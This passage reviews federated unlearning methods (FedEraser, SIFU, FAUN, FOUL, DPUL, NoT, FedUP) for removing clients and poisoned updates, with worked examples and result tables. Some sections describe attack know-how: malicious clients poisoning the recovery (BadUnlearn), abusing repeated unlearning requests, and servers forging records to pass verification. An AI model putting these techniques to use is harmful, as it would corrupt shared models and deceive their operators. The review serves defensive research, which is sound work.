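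*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) introduces Crab, which keeps the history of the most important rounds only.

### FedEraser: old lengths, new directions

FedEraser, which Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Federated Unlearning*, is older than FedRecover and needs no Hessian. The server stores the clients' updates every second round. To remove a client, it goes back to the initial model and works through the stored rounds:

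1. The retained clients train briefly on the current unlearned model, with half as many local passes as in the original training, and send their new updates.
2. The server gives each new update the length of that client's stored update from the same round.
3. It averages the results and adds the average to the model.

For a stored update $U$ and a new update $\hat{U}$, the calibrated update is

$$\tilde{U} = \lVert U \rVert\, \frac{\hat{U}}{\lVert \hat{U} \rVert}$$

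The server gives each client's new update the length of its stored one. If a client once sent (3, 4), which has length 5, and now sends (2, 0), the server uses (5, 0). In the first round, the server can use the stored updates unchanged, because the target client hasn't yet influenced the initial model.

FedEraser runs half as many rounds as retraining, with half as much training in each, so it should be four times as fast. In tests with 20 clients, it was 3.4 to 4.8 times as fast. Its test accuracy was within 0.61 percentage points of retraining on average. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 56.2%, compared with 40.8% for adding up the old updates without calibration. A membership inference attack on the departed client's CIFAR-10 images scored 0.951 on the original model and 0.629 on the unlearned one, which was slightly lower than its score on the retrained model.

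FedEraser demands far more of weak clients than FedRecover. After 1,000 rounds of training, FedEraser would need clients to come back for about 500 rounds, compared with 73 for FedRecover. The server could reduce this by storing fewer rounds, but Liu, Ma and colleagues suspect that doing so leaves more of the target client's influence in the model, because accuracy on that client's data rose when they tried it. On shopping records, however, accuracy rose almost as much on test data (from 80.1% to 92.1%) as on the target client's data (from 81.3% to 93.7%), so the model may simply have improved overall.

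### SIFU: going back to a checkpoint

In *SIFU* (Fraboni, Van Waerebeke et al., 2024), the server keeps a running estimate of each client's influence on the model, called the client's sensitivity, instead of storing updates. When a client asks to leave, the server returns to the last global model for which that client's sensitivity was below a limit, adds random noise to hide the remaining influence, and continues training without the client.

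The server calculates how far each round's average would have moved if the client had not taken part. If $\Delta_c(s)$ is that distance for client $c$ in round $s$, the sensitivity after $n$ rounds is

$$\Psi(n,c) = \sum_{s=0}^{n-1} B^{(n-s-1)K}\,\Delta_c(s)$$

where $K$ is the number of local training steps per round and $B$ describes whether later training shrinks or magnifies an early difference. With $B = 1$, the server just adds up the distances. If a client shifts the average by 0.1 in every round and the limit is 1, the server goes back to the model after round 10.

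A client's sensitivity only grows, so the server can save one checkpoint for each client when its sensitivity reaches the limit and then stop counting. In the earlier storage example, 100 checkpoints of 4 MB take 400 MB instead of 400 GB. Clients can also calculate their own $\Delta_c$ from the new global model and their own local one, so the server doesn't have to read their updates. Relying on the clients' calculations is reasonable when they want their own data removed. But an attacker could report a low sensitivity, and the server would then return to a model that already contained the attack.

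The noise gives a formal guarantee, similar to differential privacy, that the result is almost as likely as it would have been if the client had never taken part. Two parameters, $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, set how close the two likelihoods must be. With $\epsilon$ at 0.5 and $\delta$ at one in 100,000, the noise in each parameter must have a standard deviation of nearly ten times the sensitivity. Fraboni and colleagues found that adding noise to the final model, without first returning to an earlier version, ruined it on the harder image datasets.

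For neural networks, $B$ is greater than 1, and the bound quickly becomes useless. If $B$ were 1.01 and clients took ten steps per round, the bound would multiply a contribution from 100 rounds ago by about 21,000. Fraboni and colleagues therefore set $B$ to 1 in their experiments and justified this with tests, so the proof doesn't cover their neural networks.

In those experiments, each method had between a quarter and a half of the original training time, and SIFU did best on four of five datasets. In another test, 30 of 100 clients left in three groups. FedEraser removed their influence well but took more rounds than retraining to reach the required accuracy.

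SIFU suits phones better than FedRecover in one respect, because training after the checkpoint uses ordinary rounds, which the server could run with whichever retained clients are available. But it saves little training when the removed client had a strong influence. In the five-client example, the attacker shifts the first average from 1.0 to 10.8. That would immediately exceed any sensible limit, so the server would have to retrain from the initial model.

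### Attackers who wait for the recovery

An attacker can behave honestly throughout training, escape detection, and attack when the server asks clients to help recover the model. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Federated Unlearning* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this attack called BadUnlearn. The undetected malicious clients craft their updates to keep the recovered model close to the poisoned one. They don't need to know the honest clients' updates or the server's aggregation rule.

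In the main test, 20 of 100 clients poisoned a digit classifier with an untargeted attack, and the server detected and removed them. Of the 80 that remained, 20% attacked the recovery. Wang and colleagues developed two versions of UnlearnGuard to counter such attacks, one based on distance and one on direction. The table shows the error rates.

| Aggregation rule | FedRecover, no second attack | FedRecover, BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard (distance), BadUnlearn | UnlearnGuard (direction), BadUnlearn |
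|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Median | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

As the share of malicious clients in the recovery grew from 5% to 50%, FedRecover's error rose from 0.12 to 0.89, about the same as random guessing among ten digits. When the original attack was a backdoor, BadUnlearn preserved it under plain averaging, with a success rate of 98%. Under the median and the trimmed mean, the backdoor succeeded only 2% to 3% of the time, so a robust aggregation rule still helps during recovery.

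UnlearnGuard estimates client updates in the same way as FedRecover but has no fixed schedule of corrections. After five initial rounds with real updates, the server compares each estimate with the client's stored updates from the last few rounds. In the distance version, the server accepts an estimate if its distance from every stored update is no greater than the largest distance between any two of them. If the stored updates were 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, the largest distance would be 0.2. An estimate of 1.05 would pass, but 1.4 would fail because it is 0.5 away from 0.9. The server requests a real update from a client only when the estimate for that client fails.

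This gives attackers fewer chances to send anything. It works because a client that behaved honestly during training has honest stored updates, even if it intends to attack later. If an undetected attacker had also poisoned the training, the server would compare its estimates with a poisoned record. Wang and colleagues don't report how often estimates fail the check, so it is unclear how much work UnlearnGuard leaves for the clients.

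The direction version compares angles instead of distances and then rescales the estimate to the median length of the client's recent updates. As printed, its condition caps how similar the estimate can be to the stored updates, so an estimate pointing the opposite way would pass. The inequality may be a misprint, or the rescaling may account for the good results.

All these tests used a dataset of handwritten digits. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences and found that about 30% used only this dataset, which they consider naturally resistant to poisoning. Results on it can make a defence look better than it is. The same resistance makes BadUnlearn's success against FedRecover more convincing.

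Attackers can also abuse unlearning requests. *FedMUA* (2025) describes malicious requests that damage the model, and proposes that the server shrink unusually large gradients during unlearning. *FedUP* (2025) warns that attackers could trigger unlearning repeatedly so that training never stabilises. With FedRecover, an attacker with several fake accounts could get them caught one at a time, and each detection would require another 73 rounds of work from every honest client.

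### FAUN: repairing the poisoned model directly

Replaying the whole training is slow even when the server does most of it. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents FAUN, a method that starts from the poisoned model instead. It needs only the detected attackers' last ten updates and a small set of clean examples on the server, called proxy data.

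1. The server averages each attacker's last ten updates to find the direction in which that attacker was pushing the model.
2. It adjusts this direction, within a limit, to do as much damage as possible on the proxy data.
3. It averages the adjusted directions of all the attackers and uses the result to move the model the other way, while the retained clients train as usual.
4. After ten such rounds, the retained clients carry on with ordinary training.

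In Zhao and colleagues' printed formula, the server subtracts the attackers' direction, as it does with ordinary gradients. This would repeat the attack rather than reverse it, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

FAUN was tested on a digit classifier with 20 clients, six of them malicious, after 200 rounds of training. The first two columns of figures below are for an untargeted attack. For membership inference, 50% is chance level.

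| Method | Accuracy | Membership inference | Backdoor success | Time (untargeted attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 96.3% | 51.9% | 0.5% | 124 s |
| FedRecover | 92.7% | 58.2% | 0.5% | 790 s |
| FedEraser | 95.3% | 69.3% | 1.1% | 490 s |
| Crab | 93.6% | 57.9% | 0.8% | 376 s |
| Retraining | 97.8% | 48.3% | 0.3% | 406 s |

FedRecover took almost twice as long as retraining here, but the times include the server's work, which FedRecover increases by design. FAUN used 50 rounds of client training. With its default settings, FedRecover would need client training in 20 + 17 + 5 = 42 of the 200 rounds, not counting abnormality fixing. FAUN finishes sooner and comes closer to retraining, but it doesn't require less client training.

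FedRecover also fell further short of retraining than it did in its designers' tests. One possible reason is that clients made five passes over their data per round, so their updates were not the single gradients that FedRecover's formula assumes.

The server doesn't know in advance which clients will be attackers, so it has to keep the last ten updates of every client. In the storage example, these take 4 GB, a hundredth of the size of FedRecover's history. There is no proof that FAUN removes the effects of attacks from before those ten rounds. Zhao and colleagues rely on the assumption that attackers keep pushing in a consistent direction, which would be false for an attacker that changed its target during training.

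FAUN's proxy data poses the same difficulty as FLTrust's root dataset. Cao and colleagues tried repairing a poisoned digit classifier by training it on clean data alone. They needed about 1,000 examples to match FedRecover, and the result was much worse when the examples didn't resemble the clients' data. FAUN probably depends less on its proxy data, because the retained clients also train, but the same kind of mismatch could distort the direction it removes.

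### The stored history as a privacy risk

FedRecover and FedEraser need the server to see each client's update, so they don't work with ordinary secure aggregation. The server must also keep those updates for as long as anyone might ask for unlearning. Updates can reveal training data. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) reports recovering 78% of the training sentences word for word in one test, even from gradients averaged over several clients.

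Cao and colleagues argue that storing updates creates no new risk if the server is never compromised, or if an attacker already controls it before training and would see every update anyway. They concede that it does create a risk if someone breaks in after training, which is the case an operator should worry about most. That attacker would find up to 1,000 updates from each client, including clients who stopped taking part long ago, instead of just one model. A court order or a new owner could expose the same files without a break-in.

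The stored history is also hard to reconcile with the right to erasure. When someone leaves, the server can delete that person's own updates, because FedRecover uses only those of the retained clients. But it also uses the original global models, which the departed person helped to train, and the retained clients' updates were computed from those models. An operator who keeps these models and updates for the next recovery therefore still stores data that the departed person influenced, even after removing that influence from the model in use.

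Unlearning can reveal the data it is supposed to remove. In *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning*, Zhou and Zhu (2025) show that a curious server can reconstruct features or labels of the forgotten data by comparing the model before and after unlearning. A server that keeps the archive has both versions.

Some systems try to protect the stored history. *Efficient Federated Unlearning with Adaptive Differential Privacy Preservation* (2024) combines selective storage with differential privacy. In *PDLRecover* (2025), clients compute their contributions to the recovery privately, and the system combines them without revealing any single one. Other designs hold the history as secret shares. SIFU's checkpoints are the least revealing of the histories described here, because each is a global model that many clients trained together and that the server had already sent to them.

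## Unlearning on the server alone: FOUL

FedRecover and the other methods that work from stored updates still need retained clients for some rounds. A method that ran on the server alone would work even if every phone had since gone offline or been replaced. However, according to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a server without the clients' raw data can only unlearn approximately, so traces of the target client's data may remain in the model.

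*Computation and Communication Efficient Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Hansaja and colleagues, 2026) divides FOUL, short for Federated On-server Unlearning, into a preparatory stage during training and a later unlearning stage. The second stage runs without any data on the server, but it still needs the clients, despite what the method's name suggests.

### What clients do before anyone leaves

In the first stage, each client trains a model that turns an image into two codes, which are short lists of numbers. For a sketch of a dog, the shared code should capture what all pictures of dogs have in common, and the specific code should capture the rest, such as the pencil strokes. Four training goals separate them:

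- Images of the same class should have similar shared codes.
- Specific codes should vary within a class.
- A classifier should be able to predict the label from the shared code.
- A decoder should be able to rebuild the image from both codes together.

In FOUL's algorithm, all clients train in the same way during this stage, so the operator doesn't need to know in advance who will leave. The FOUL paper suggests otherwise when it says that the stage encodes features of the clients to be forgotten. But the operator must have prepared the model before a deletion request arrives, and every client has to train the extra decoder even if nobody ever leaves.

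When a client leaves, FOUL changes only the encoder that produces the specific code. The rest of the model stays frozen, although it also learned from that client's data. FOUL therefore cannot remove anything the frozen layers have memorised about the client.

### The second stage still needs the target client

Each unlearning round has three steps.

1. The server sends the specific encoder to all clients, including those it is supposed to forget.
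2. Every client trains this encoder on its own data and uploads the result.
3. The server combines the updates so that the model moves towards what the retained clients want and away from what the target clients want.

If $\bar{g}$ is the plain average of the updates, and $g_R$ and $g_F$ are weighted sums of the retained and the target clients' updates, the combined update is

$$g = \bar{g} + \kappa\,\lVert \bar{g} \rVert\, \frac{g_R - g_F}{\lVert g_R - g_F \rVert}$$

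The server finds the weights by solving a small optimisation problem with one unknown per client. The constant $\kappa$ limits how far the result can depart from the average, and a value of 0.5 worked best in most tests.

Suppose a retained client sends (4, 3), the target client sends (4, −3), and both have equal weight. The average is (4, 0), and the updates differ only in the second entry. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, the server adds (0, 2) to the average and moves the model by (4, 2). The first entry, on which the clients agree, stays at 4, and the second moves towards the retained client's value.

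FOUL therefore cannot unlearn a client that has already left. The server could reuse the client's last stored update, but that update would become stale as the model changed, and the experiments do not test reusing it. An attacker could also exploit FOUL by sending the reverse of the change it wants, because the server moves the model away from the target client's update.

### Does FOUL outperform retraining?

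Nguyen and colleagues tested FOUL on four image collections, each with four domains. In PACS, the domains are photographs, paintings, sketches and cartoons. In TerraIncognita, they are four locations where camera traps photographed wild animals. Five of the 20 clients held images from each domain, and FOUL had to forget all five clients of one domain.

| | Accuracy on forgotten data | Accuracy on retained data | Test accuracy | Membership inference |
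|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, retraining | 70.5% | 82.8% | 77.5% | 50.0% |
| PACS, FOUL first stage only | 69.5% | 93.1% | 77.1% | 53.8% |
| PACS, FOUL both stages | 71.0% | 92.3% | 76.4% | 51.9% |
| TerraIncognita, retraining | 30.6% | 42.4% | 38.9% | 50.7% |
| TerraIncognita, FOUL both stages | 29.9% | 42.1% | 39.2% | 57.1% |

FOUL's claim to outperform retraining rests mainly on its accuracy on the retained data in PACS, which is 9.5 percentage points higher than the retrained model's. The published table lists the gain as 14.49 points, which does not match its own accuracy figures. Unlearning is supposed to reproduce the retrained model, so a large difference in either direction is a deviation from the target. FOUL's test accuracy is also slightly lower than the retrained model's, so the gain on the retained clients' data did not carry over to new images. That gain probably comes from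 FOUL's different model and training method, not from better forgetting.

If the first-stage model had trained on all 20 clients, it should have done better on the forgotten domain than a model trained without that domain, but it did slightly worse. The second stage would then have had almost nothing to remove. In the published equations, the classifier also uses only the shared code, which stays frozen, so the second stage could not change any prediction. The accuracies do change, so the tested classifier must have worked differently.

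FOUL still came closer to retraining than the eight other unlearning methods in the comparison, whose membership inference scores were 55.7% to 75.2% on PACS and 60.5% to 84.0% on TerraIncognita. These scores are imperfect evidence, because *SMI* (2026) offers a proof that audits based on membership inference have unavoidable errors. Small differences in accuracy can also come from batch-normalisation layers rather than from unlearning. Many image models, including the ResNet-18 used for PACS, store running averages of their training data in these layers. An audit of 263 released models, *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint* (2026), found that the gap between the unlearned and retrained models changes when both handle these averages in the same way.

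Nguyen and colleagues also propose a measure called time-to-forget, the average drop in accuracy on the forgotten data per round. FOUL lost more than 0.32 points per round and finished within 50 rounds, while retraining lost 0.13 points per round over 75 rounds. Because the measure counts only the speed of this drop, a method that ruined the model would also score very well.

In each round, a FOUL client transfers 16.02 MB instead of the 42.73 MB needed for retraining, and computes about 60% less. At the average mobile upload speed, the transfer takes 9 seconds instead of 23. A rival method, FUSED, transfers only 0.98 MB. In the experiments, all clients took part in every round, and Nguyen and colleagues say that FOUL works best with fewer than about 100 clients. FOUL is better suited to a group of hospitals, where a departing member might agree to help, than to phones.

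### How the old model can pass back what it learned

In 2022, Wu and colleagues proposed a method that needs no client at the time of deletion. The server subtracts all of the target client's past updates from the final model, then repairs the damage by distillation. *On Knowledge Editing in Federated Learning* (2023) notes that this distillation requires no client data. The repair matters because subtraction alone can badly damage the model. In the earlier five-client example, it moved the model from 1.0 to −9.

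In distillation, the server runs a set of inputs through the old model, called the teacher, and trains the damaged model, the student, to produce the same outputs. The inputs can be unlabelled public images. *FedQUIT* (2024) criticises such methods for relying on these proxy data and on a stored history of each client's updates.

The teacher is also the model that learned from the target client. Suppose only that client had photographs of a rare bird. The teacher assigns a probability of 0.9 to the right species for a similar public picture, whereas a model retrained without that client's data would assign 0.2. Distillation trains the student towards 0.9, because the server cannot identify which of the teacher's outputs depend on the target client.

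Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Phase Federated Deep Unlearning via Weight-Aware Rollback and Reconstruction*, observed this with a backdoor. Its success rate rose again during the first rounds of distillation on CIFAR-10, and during the last thirty rounds on a reduced version of ImageNet, a large photo collection. This may happen even if the proxy images don't contain the trigger, because the old model could slightly favour the attacker's class on images that resemble the trigger, and the student would copy that preference.

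### DPUL: rolling back individual parameters

Zhou and colleagues' own method, DPUL, does not use the old model as a teacher. It works in three steps, all on the server:

1. For every parameter and round, the server compares the target client's update with the combined update of the others. If the target's is more than six times as large, the server returns the parameter to its value before that round and keeps it there.
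2. The server trains small neural networks, called variational autoencoders, to turn each round's original parameters into the rolled-back ones. It then runs the final model through them to remove weaker traces.
3. It retrains the result on a small dataset of its own.

If the target client changed a parameter by 0.7 in round 30 and the others changed it by 0.1, the parameter goes back to its value after round 29. The model also loses the other clients' later updates to that parameter, so it needs repair.

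Zhou and colleagues tested DPUL on pre-trained image models with a backdoor from one of five clients. These are the results on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Normal accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 86.6% | 74.7% |
| After rollback | 79.7% | 7.2% |
| After rollback and autoencoders | 75.9% | 7.6% |
| After all three steps | 87.7% | 4.2% |
| Repair without the first two steps | 87.9% | 46.1% |
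| Pre-trained model with server data only | 80.8% | 3.0% |

Rollback removed most of the backdoor. The autoencoders reduced accuracy without weakening the backdoor further, so this test gives no reason to include them. As the last row shows, the server could reach 80.8% with no client contribution. On the reduced ImageNet, in a test without a backdoor, the server's data alone gave 66.7%, more than the 62.0% the federation had reached. DPUL's high accuracy after unlearning is therefore due in large part to pre-training and the server's own data.

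The results also depend on the threshold of six. Before the repair step, a threshold of one reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.3%, and a threshold of ten left the backdoor working 36% of the time. Researchers who planted the backdoor can choose the threshold by measuring how often the backdoor still works, which an operator with a real deletion request cannot do.

DPUL was nearly 12 times as fast as retraining, and its running time does not depend on the number of clients. Like FedRecover, it requires the server to read and store every client's updates, although Zhou and colleagues reduce the storage by training only small adapters.

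### Server-only removal with a proof

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Forgettable Federated Linear Learning with Certified Data Unlearning*, make removal easier by restricting the model. They start from a pre-trained network with parameters $w_0$ and replace it with its linear approximation:

$$\tilde{f}(x; w) = f(x; w_0) + \langle \nabla_w f(x; w_0),\, w - w_0 \rangle$$

The network's output can still depend on the input $x$ in complicated ways, but it now changes in proportion to any change in the parameters. With a squared-error loss, the training loss forms a bowl with the same curvature everywhere. The server can then reach the bottom from any point in one Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature.

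In the five-client example, suppose each client's loss is half the squared distance from its preferred value. Training on all five clients gives 10.8. At that value, the average gradient of the four honest clients is 10.8 − 1.0 = 9.8 and the curvature is 1, so the Newton step gives 10.8 − 9.8 / 1 = 1.0, the same result as retraining.

Clients have to upload their gradients at the end of training, but they do nothing when a client leaves. If training has converged, all the gradients add up to zero, so the server needs only the target client's gradient. The attacker's is −39.2 and the four honest ones add up to 39.2. But an attacker could report a false gradient and spoil its own removal. Using the retained clients' gradients avoids this, but the server must then have collected one from every phone, including those that missed the last round.

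The server also needs the curvature, which depends on the retained clients' data. It estimates the curvature from its own dataset, which comes from a trusted participant that will never leave. If the estimate in the example were 1.2 instead of 1, the step would be about 8.2 and the model would end at 2.6.

Jin and colleagues proved a bound on the expected squared distance between the unlearned and retrained parameters. It has three parts: the error left by federated training, the error from approximating the Newton step, and the mismatch between the server's data and the clients'. The method adds no noise, so unlike SIFU's guarantee, the bound does not limit how well an attacker could detect the remaining influence.

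The theory assumes that all clients draw their data from the same distribution, which is unlikely for phones. The linear approximation also holds only near the pre-trained model, so it suits small adjustments better than learning something new. In some tests, Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing a large image model such as CLIP and training only a final linear layer. In those tests, backdoors succeeded roughly 70% to 94% of the time before unlearning, and unlearning brought that rate close to the retrained model's 5% to 10%.

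In the experiments on digits and clothing, the server's dataset was a random tenth of the images, so it resembled the clients' data by design. The method also needs a penalty on large parameters, and the best penalty strength varied from 0.01 for digits to 1 or more for CIFAR-10. As with DPUL's threshold, an operator would have to choose this strength without a retrained model for comparison.

### Proving that the server ran the procedure

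A server that unlearns alone could also falsely claim to have done so. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira et al., 2025) distinguishes correctness, meaning the server followed the promised procedure, from completeness, meaning the target's influence is gone.

Cryptography can help check that the server has unlearned correctly. In *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), devices commit to hashes of their updates, and anyone can calculate the hash of a sum from the hashes of its parts. As a toy example, let the hash of $x$ be $2^x$. The updates 1, 2 and 3 then have the hashes 2, 4 and 8. If the server removes client 3 and reports a sum of 3, anyone can check that $2^3 = 2 \times 4$. If it secretly leaves client 3 in, the sum is 6 and the check fails.

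The check does not show that the model has forgotten client 3, because a server that subtracted old updates correctly and ended at −9 in the five-client example would also pass. The scheme also requires client devices to decrypt the result and upload the values that open their commitments. The departing device has to wait for these values before it can leave.

A zero-knowledge proof could cover a more complicated procedure, but Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues warn of large proofs and long delays for big models. An enclave is faster and can show which unlearning code it loaded, but not that the code ran to the end without interference. A shared ledger can preserve a record of requests and model versions, but even an accurate record does not show that the unlearning worked.

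### Testing the model from outside

A departing client can also run its own test on the new model. In *VeriFi* (2022), the client selects unusual examples from its data as markers before leaving, then checks whether the model's error on them rises. In another version, the client plants a backdoor through its training data. If the trigger stops working, the client takes this as a sign that the server has removed its data. Both versions require the client to stay in contact after asking to leave.

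Poisoning defences are meant to stop clients from planting backdoors, and *TruVRF* (2024) points out that they may remove the trigger and defeat the test. The client would then find no backdoor and conclude that the server had unlearned its data, even if the server had done nothing. Jin and colleagues found that averaging over more clients weakens a backdoor, so one phone among thousands might be unable to plant one.

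*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes a scheme that reverses the signal, in which a backdoor becomes active only after the server removes the data. This avoids mistaking a filtered trigger for successful unlearning, but it leaves a working backdoor in the new model.

A dishonest server can defeat even stricter checks. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024) tested one check that repeats the server's recorded training steps and another that uses backdoors. A specially designed form of retraining passed the first with zero error and almost always passed the second. Another method, which forged the training record, needed less computation. It kept most errors below 0.001, enough to pass the first check at that threshold, but the backdoor check usually caught it.

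### Google's audit of June 2026

*New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) presents a Google Research method that compares the outputs of several models. The underlying paper, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (Ribero, Schrab and Gretton, 2026), first examines the usual two-sample test for whether the unlearned and retrained models produce different distributions of outputs.

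That test can reject a model that never saw the deleted data. Ribero and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and tried to make it forget ten images. They also retrained it without those images, changing either the number of steps or the batch size. Even with a small difference allowed, the test rejected the model retrained with half as many steps every time and the one retrained with a different batch size 40% of the time.

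They therefore added the original model to the comparison. If $M$ is the original model, $M_u$ the unlearned one and $M_r$ the retrained one, the new test starts from the assumption that

$$d(M_u, M_r) \le d(M_u, M)$$

where $d$ is the maximum mean discrepancy, an established measure of the difference between two distributions. The auditor reports a failure if the evidence shows that the unlearned model is closer to the original. Both retrained models passed every time. So did a method that trains on random labels for the deleted images, while fine-tuning, pruning and a method called Selective Synaptic Dampening failed every time. Ribero and colleagues used simplified versions of these methods and warn against ranking them by the results.

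Passing the three-model test is weak evidence of forgetting. Suppose the original model has an average confidence of 0.9 on the deleted images and the retrained model 0.5. An unlearned model at 0.69 is slightly closer to the retrained one and would pass, although almost half of the original difference remains. The paper's new statistical measures can detect small local differences, but they do not yet work in this test.

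The auditor also needs a retrained model, which an operator would not normally have. If the server and its clients produced one for the audit, an outside auditor would have to trust the server to run that training honestly.

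## Unlearning with a few rounds of client work: NoT and PDF

If the retained clients repair the model in ordinary training rounds, the server doesn't need its own data or the old model as a teacher. It only has to damage the model first, in a way that weakens the target client's influence without forcing the retained clients to train from scratch.

### Flipping the sign of the first layer

In *NoT* (Khalil, Brunswic and colleagues, 2025), the server multiplies every weight in the model's first layer by −1. The retained clients then train as usual. The target client only sends its request and can delete its data at once, and nobody has to store old updates.

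Suppose the first layer of a two-layer network multiplies its input by 2 and the second multiplies by 3, so an input of 1 gives 6. Flipping the sign of the first layer's weight changes the output to −6. In an image model, the first layer would still detect the same edges but pass them on with the opposite sign. The later layers would then give wrong answers because training had adjusted them to the original signs. Khalil and colleagues call this mutual adjustment of layers co-adaptation.

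The flip deletes nothing by itself, because anyone could flip the weights back and recover the original model. The forgetting has to come from the training that follows. Ordinary training without the target client also forgets, but slowly, because a finished model has little left to correct. Khalil and colleagues express this as a limit on the training time $t$. For plain gradient descent it is

$$t \ge \frac{(\delta_t - \delta_0)^2}{L^2\,\lvert \ell_0 - \ell_t \rvert}$$

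where $\delta$ is the difference between the model's loss on the retained and the forgotten data, $\ell$ is the loss on the retained data, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which $\delta$ can change as the parameters move. Suppose $\delta$ has to change by 1 and $L$ is 1. If the retained loss can fall by only 0.01, training takes at least 100 units of time, but if it can fall by 2, the minimum is 0.5. This is a lower limit, so a large initial loss makes fast forgetting possible but doesn't guarantee it.

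Random weights would also raise the loss, but they would erase what the first layer had learned. In the tiny network, changing the 3 to −3 restores the original output, so the flipped first layer can still be part of a good model. Khalil and colleagues prove a version of this for certain activation functions, such as tanh, but only conjecture it for ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and is far more common in image models.

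The experiments support using a flip. On a vision transformer, random weights or added noise in the first layer worked about as well as leaving the layer unchanged, while the flip came closest to retraining. Flipping later layers caused less forgetting, and flipping several layers slows the recovery.

### How much work NoT saves

In the main tests, one of ten clients left and the data was evenly distributed. "Training on" means the retained clients continued training without a flip. The last column shows NoT's communication as a share of retraining's, and its share of computation was almost the same.

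| Data and model | Accuracy on forgotten data: retraining | NoT | Training on | Membership inference: retraining | NoT | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 83.1% | 83.9% | 85.6% | 50.2% | 50.2% | 53% |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 53.3% | 55.2% | 56.1% | 49.7% | 49.6% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.7% | 91.6% | 97.4% | 49.4% | 52.2% | 44% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.0% | 72.0% | 88.8% | 50.3% | 55.2% | 83% |
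| Caltech-101, vision transformer | 48.3% | 50.8% | 94.2% | 49.7% | 50.1% | 46% |

Test accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of retraining throughout. The transformer gives the clearest evidence for the flip, because continued training alone left almost all of the memorised data in place. The small networks had memorised little, so they hardly test the method. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, NoT removed only part of the influence and still needed most of the work of retraining.

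When the departing client had planted a backdoor in the transformer, NoT and retraining gave nearly the same result on that client's data (15.6% and 15.7%), but NoT still needed 81% as much communication as retraining. A rival method, FCU, did about as well with 60%, and it also came closer than NoT to retraining in both ResNet-18 tests. However, FCU needs the target client's data, so it can't be used when that client is an attacker or a phone that is no longer available.

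Even 44% of retraining is a lot for a phone. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so a client exchanges about 90 MB per round. NoT's total of 542 GB, divided among nine clients, is roughly 670 rounds if it includes traffic in both directions. Any retained clients could do these rounds. NoT is compatible with secure aggregation because the server needs only the global model and the average of the new updates.

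### Cutting only the weights that attackers changed

Flipping a whole layer also disrupts what honest clients contributed to it. *FedUP*, a 2025 method for removing detected attackers (a different method from 2026 has the same name), disables only weights on which attackers and honest clients disagree. The server uses the individual models from the last training round:

1. It averages the honest clients' models and, separately, the attackers' models.
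2. For each weight, it squares the difference between the two averages and multiplies the result by the weight's value in the global model.
3. In every convolutional and fully connected layer, it takes the weights with the highest scores and sets them to zero in the honest average.
4. The honest clients train for a few more rounds.

Suppose the honest clients' average is 0.5 for one weight and 0.1 for another, the attackers' average is 0.9 and 0.5, and the global model has 0.6 and 0.2. Both differences are 0.4, but the scores are 0.096 and 0.032, so the first weight ranks higher. As printed, the algorithm multiplies by the weight's signed value, which would put every negative weight at the bottom of the ranking. The explanation refers to magnitude, so the designers probably used the absolute value.

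In one backdoor test, 9 of 20 clients were malicious and the data was evenly distributed. Accuracy on the attackers' data fell from 93% to 3%, compared with 2% after retraining, while test accuracy fell from 75% to 74%. Recovery took 3 rounds, while retraining took 37. Across 30 tests with backdoors or wrong labels, recovery took 1 to 4 rounds and retraining took 19 to 75.

For each test, the designers report the pruning share that worked best, between 3% and 12%. An operator would have to set it in advance. The designers offer a formula based on how similar the clients' updates are, and found that small deviations from the best share made little difference. The results show that the attacks stopped working, but other traces of the attackers' data may remain, because the tests measured accuracy and recovery time but not membership inference.

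NoT was also reimplemented and compared with FedUP on removing backdoors. NoT needed 5 to 20 rounds, while FedUP needed one to three. When data was spread unevenly across clients, NoT's test accuracy often hadn't fully recovered after 20 rounds. But FedUP requires knowing which clients are malicious and having access to their models separately from the others, and ordinary secure aggregation prevents that access.

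### When FedUP removes an honest client

In a test with 20 clients and evenly distributed data, the server wrongly removed one honest client. Test accuracy fell from 75% to 74%, and the model recovered in three rounds. With uneven data, accuracy fell from 75% to 73%, and the model recovered in five rounds.

Accuracy on the removed client's own data fell from 98% to 83% in the first case and from 87% to 82% in the second. Both results are well above the test accuracy, so the model still retained much of what it had learned from that data. The FedUP paper describes this as desirable because the data was useful, but it would be a failure if the client had asked to leave. It happens because honest clients' weights resemble each other, which leaves little difference for FedUP to cut. The tests also used only moderately uneven data, so they don't show how much the model would lose if the detector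 removed the only speaker of a dialect.

FedUP sets a minimum number of rounds between repairs, for example ten, so that attackers can't trigger one repair after another. The next repair then removes everyone the server has detected in the meantime, but an attacker's earlier influence can stay in the model until then.

### Deciding which clients have to return

NoT and FedUP involve all retained clients, at least in their experiments, while clustered retraining involves fewer. Romandini and colleagues describe KNOT, a method for asynchronous training, in which clients don't wait for one another. The server divides clients into clusters, and when one client leaves, only its own cluster retrains. Ng and colleagues report that KNOT was up to 85% faster than competing methods, but the server has more to coordinate.

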